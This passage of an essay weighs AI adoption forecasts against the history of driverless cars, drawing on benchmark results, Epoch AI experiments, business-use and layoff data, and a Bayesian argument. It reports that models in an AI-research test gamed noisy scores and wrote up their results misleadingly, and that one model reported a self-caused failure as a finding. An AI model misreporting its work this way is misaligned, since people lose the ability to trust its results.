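The last row has the clearest evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that by May 2026 a model had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. He considers the test effectively exhausted, since some of the remaining failures may be faults in the test itself. Karpathy's emphasis had also changed. Dubach, in *Karpathy's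 Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as having "never felt more behind as a programmer" and lists, among the lessons of a later interview, that AI improves fastest on tasks whose results can be reliably checked.

AI research looks like another checkable task, because researchers can test whether a new training method raises a model's score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve on the starting point.

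Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and wrote up their results misleadingly. Making 500 attempts at a proof raises the chance of success without letting a wrong answer through, but when scores are noisy, more attempts make a false success more likely. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. So for now people have to check the work, and the savings shrink as they did in the 50-minute example. Owen and Bye add that progress has been "exceptionally fast", so the result describes October 2026 and may not last.

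The evidence on business use is mixed. According to Lichtenberg, Census Bureau figures that Goldman Sachs published in December 2026 showed that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, up from 19.5% six months earlier (Fortune, 2026). The December share exceeded the 22.7% implied by businesses' own mid-year plans. If the share kept rising by 5.5 points every six months, it would reach 90% in late 2032. That would be ten years after ChatGPT appeared, or about half of Brooks's minimum time for software.

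Extending a straight line is a crude way to forecast, however, and growth among the smallest firms has already slowed. The survey also counts a business that hardly uses AI the same as one that uses it constantly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI could reach nearly every business by the early 2030s and still be decades from changing how most of them operate, in which case both sides could claim to have been right.

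Forecasts about jobs look most like the forecasts about cars. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave merely delayed, as carmakers said of driverless cars. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The monthly number peaked in May 2026 and had fallen by more than 95% by October. These figures leave out jobs that companies stopped filling, so they understate the effect. Companies may also keep workers for reasons unrelated to their output, in which case a lack of layoffs is weak evidence about what AI can do.

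Epoch AI tested the work more directly by giving six models 11 tasks that its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements for an acceptable result. They count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. A person has to catch such a mistake before anyone relies on the result.

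Replacing a whole job is also harder than automating its parts. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and there is an 80% chance for each that AI will be able to do it by 2030. If those chances were independent, the probability that AI could do all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. The true figure is higher, because one better model would help with many tasks at once, but it can't exceed 80%. In the meantime, the likely result is that a person keeps the job but does fewer of the tasks. Clark writes that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, and those people still have jobs. This fits Brooks's prediction from early 2025, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that coding would not soon end as a job and that doctors, drivers and scientists would not soon be replaced.

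But the delay could end abruptly. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that task. Work that is 65% acceptable saves a company little, but once the work is good enough, the company can hand over the task at once. Robotaxi rides followed a similar pattern. There were very few for years, and then rides in California increased sevenfold in 2024.

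### What one technology can show

Even for forecasts about robots and whole jobs, the wait for driverless cars doesn't provide a number of years to apply, because its length depends on the starting date used.

| Start | Wait until anyone could ride in San Francisco (June 2024) |
|---|---|
| A self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon University, 1986 | About 38 years |
| A Pentagon-sponsored race for driverless cars in a mock city, 2007 | About 17 years |
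| Karpathy's faultless ride, about 2014 | About 10 years |
| General Motors' promise to investors, November 2017 | Less than 7 years |

The end date is just as uncertain. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving had not taken a decade "because it didn't take it yet". By his standard, it will be finished when people no longer need to learn to drive. A forecaster could use the same history to predict that AI agents will need either seven more years or forty.

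The forecast also depends heavily on which technology is chosen as the precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that language models have made translation software relatively easy to build, and a forecaster who started with translation instead of cars would expect a much shorter wait. People remember driverless cars because the promises about them were so public and so wrong, which isn't evidence that cars are a typical case.

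A small calculation shows how much a single case should count. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that AI products usually take a long time to spread and that they usually spread quickly. She then learns that driverless cars took a long time. If that had an 80% chance of happening in the slow world and a 40% chance in the fast one, her belief in the slow world should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

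That is a real change, but it leaves her far from certain. If she thinks cars would have been slow in either world, because they are heavy machines moving among people, the two chances are equal and she should stay at 50%. She would learn more from how long AI takes to spread in work such as bookkeeping or customer service, where nobody has to build a car but mistakes are still expensive.
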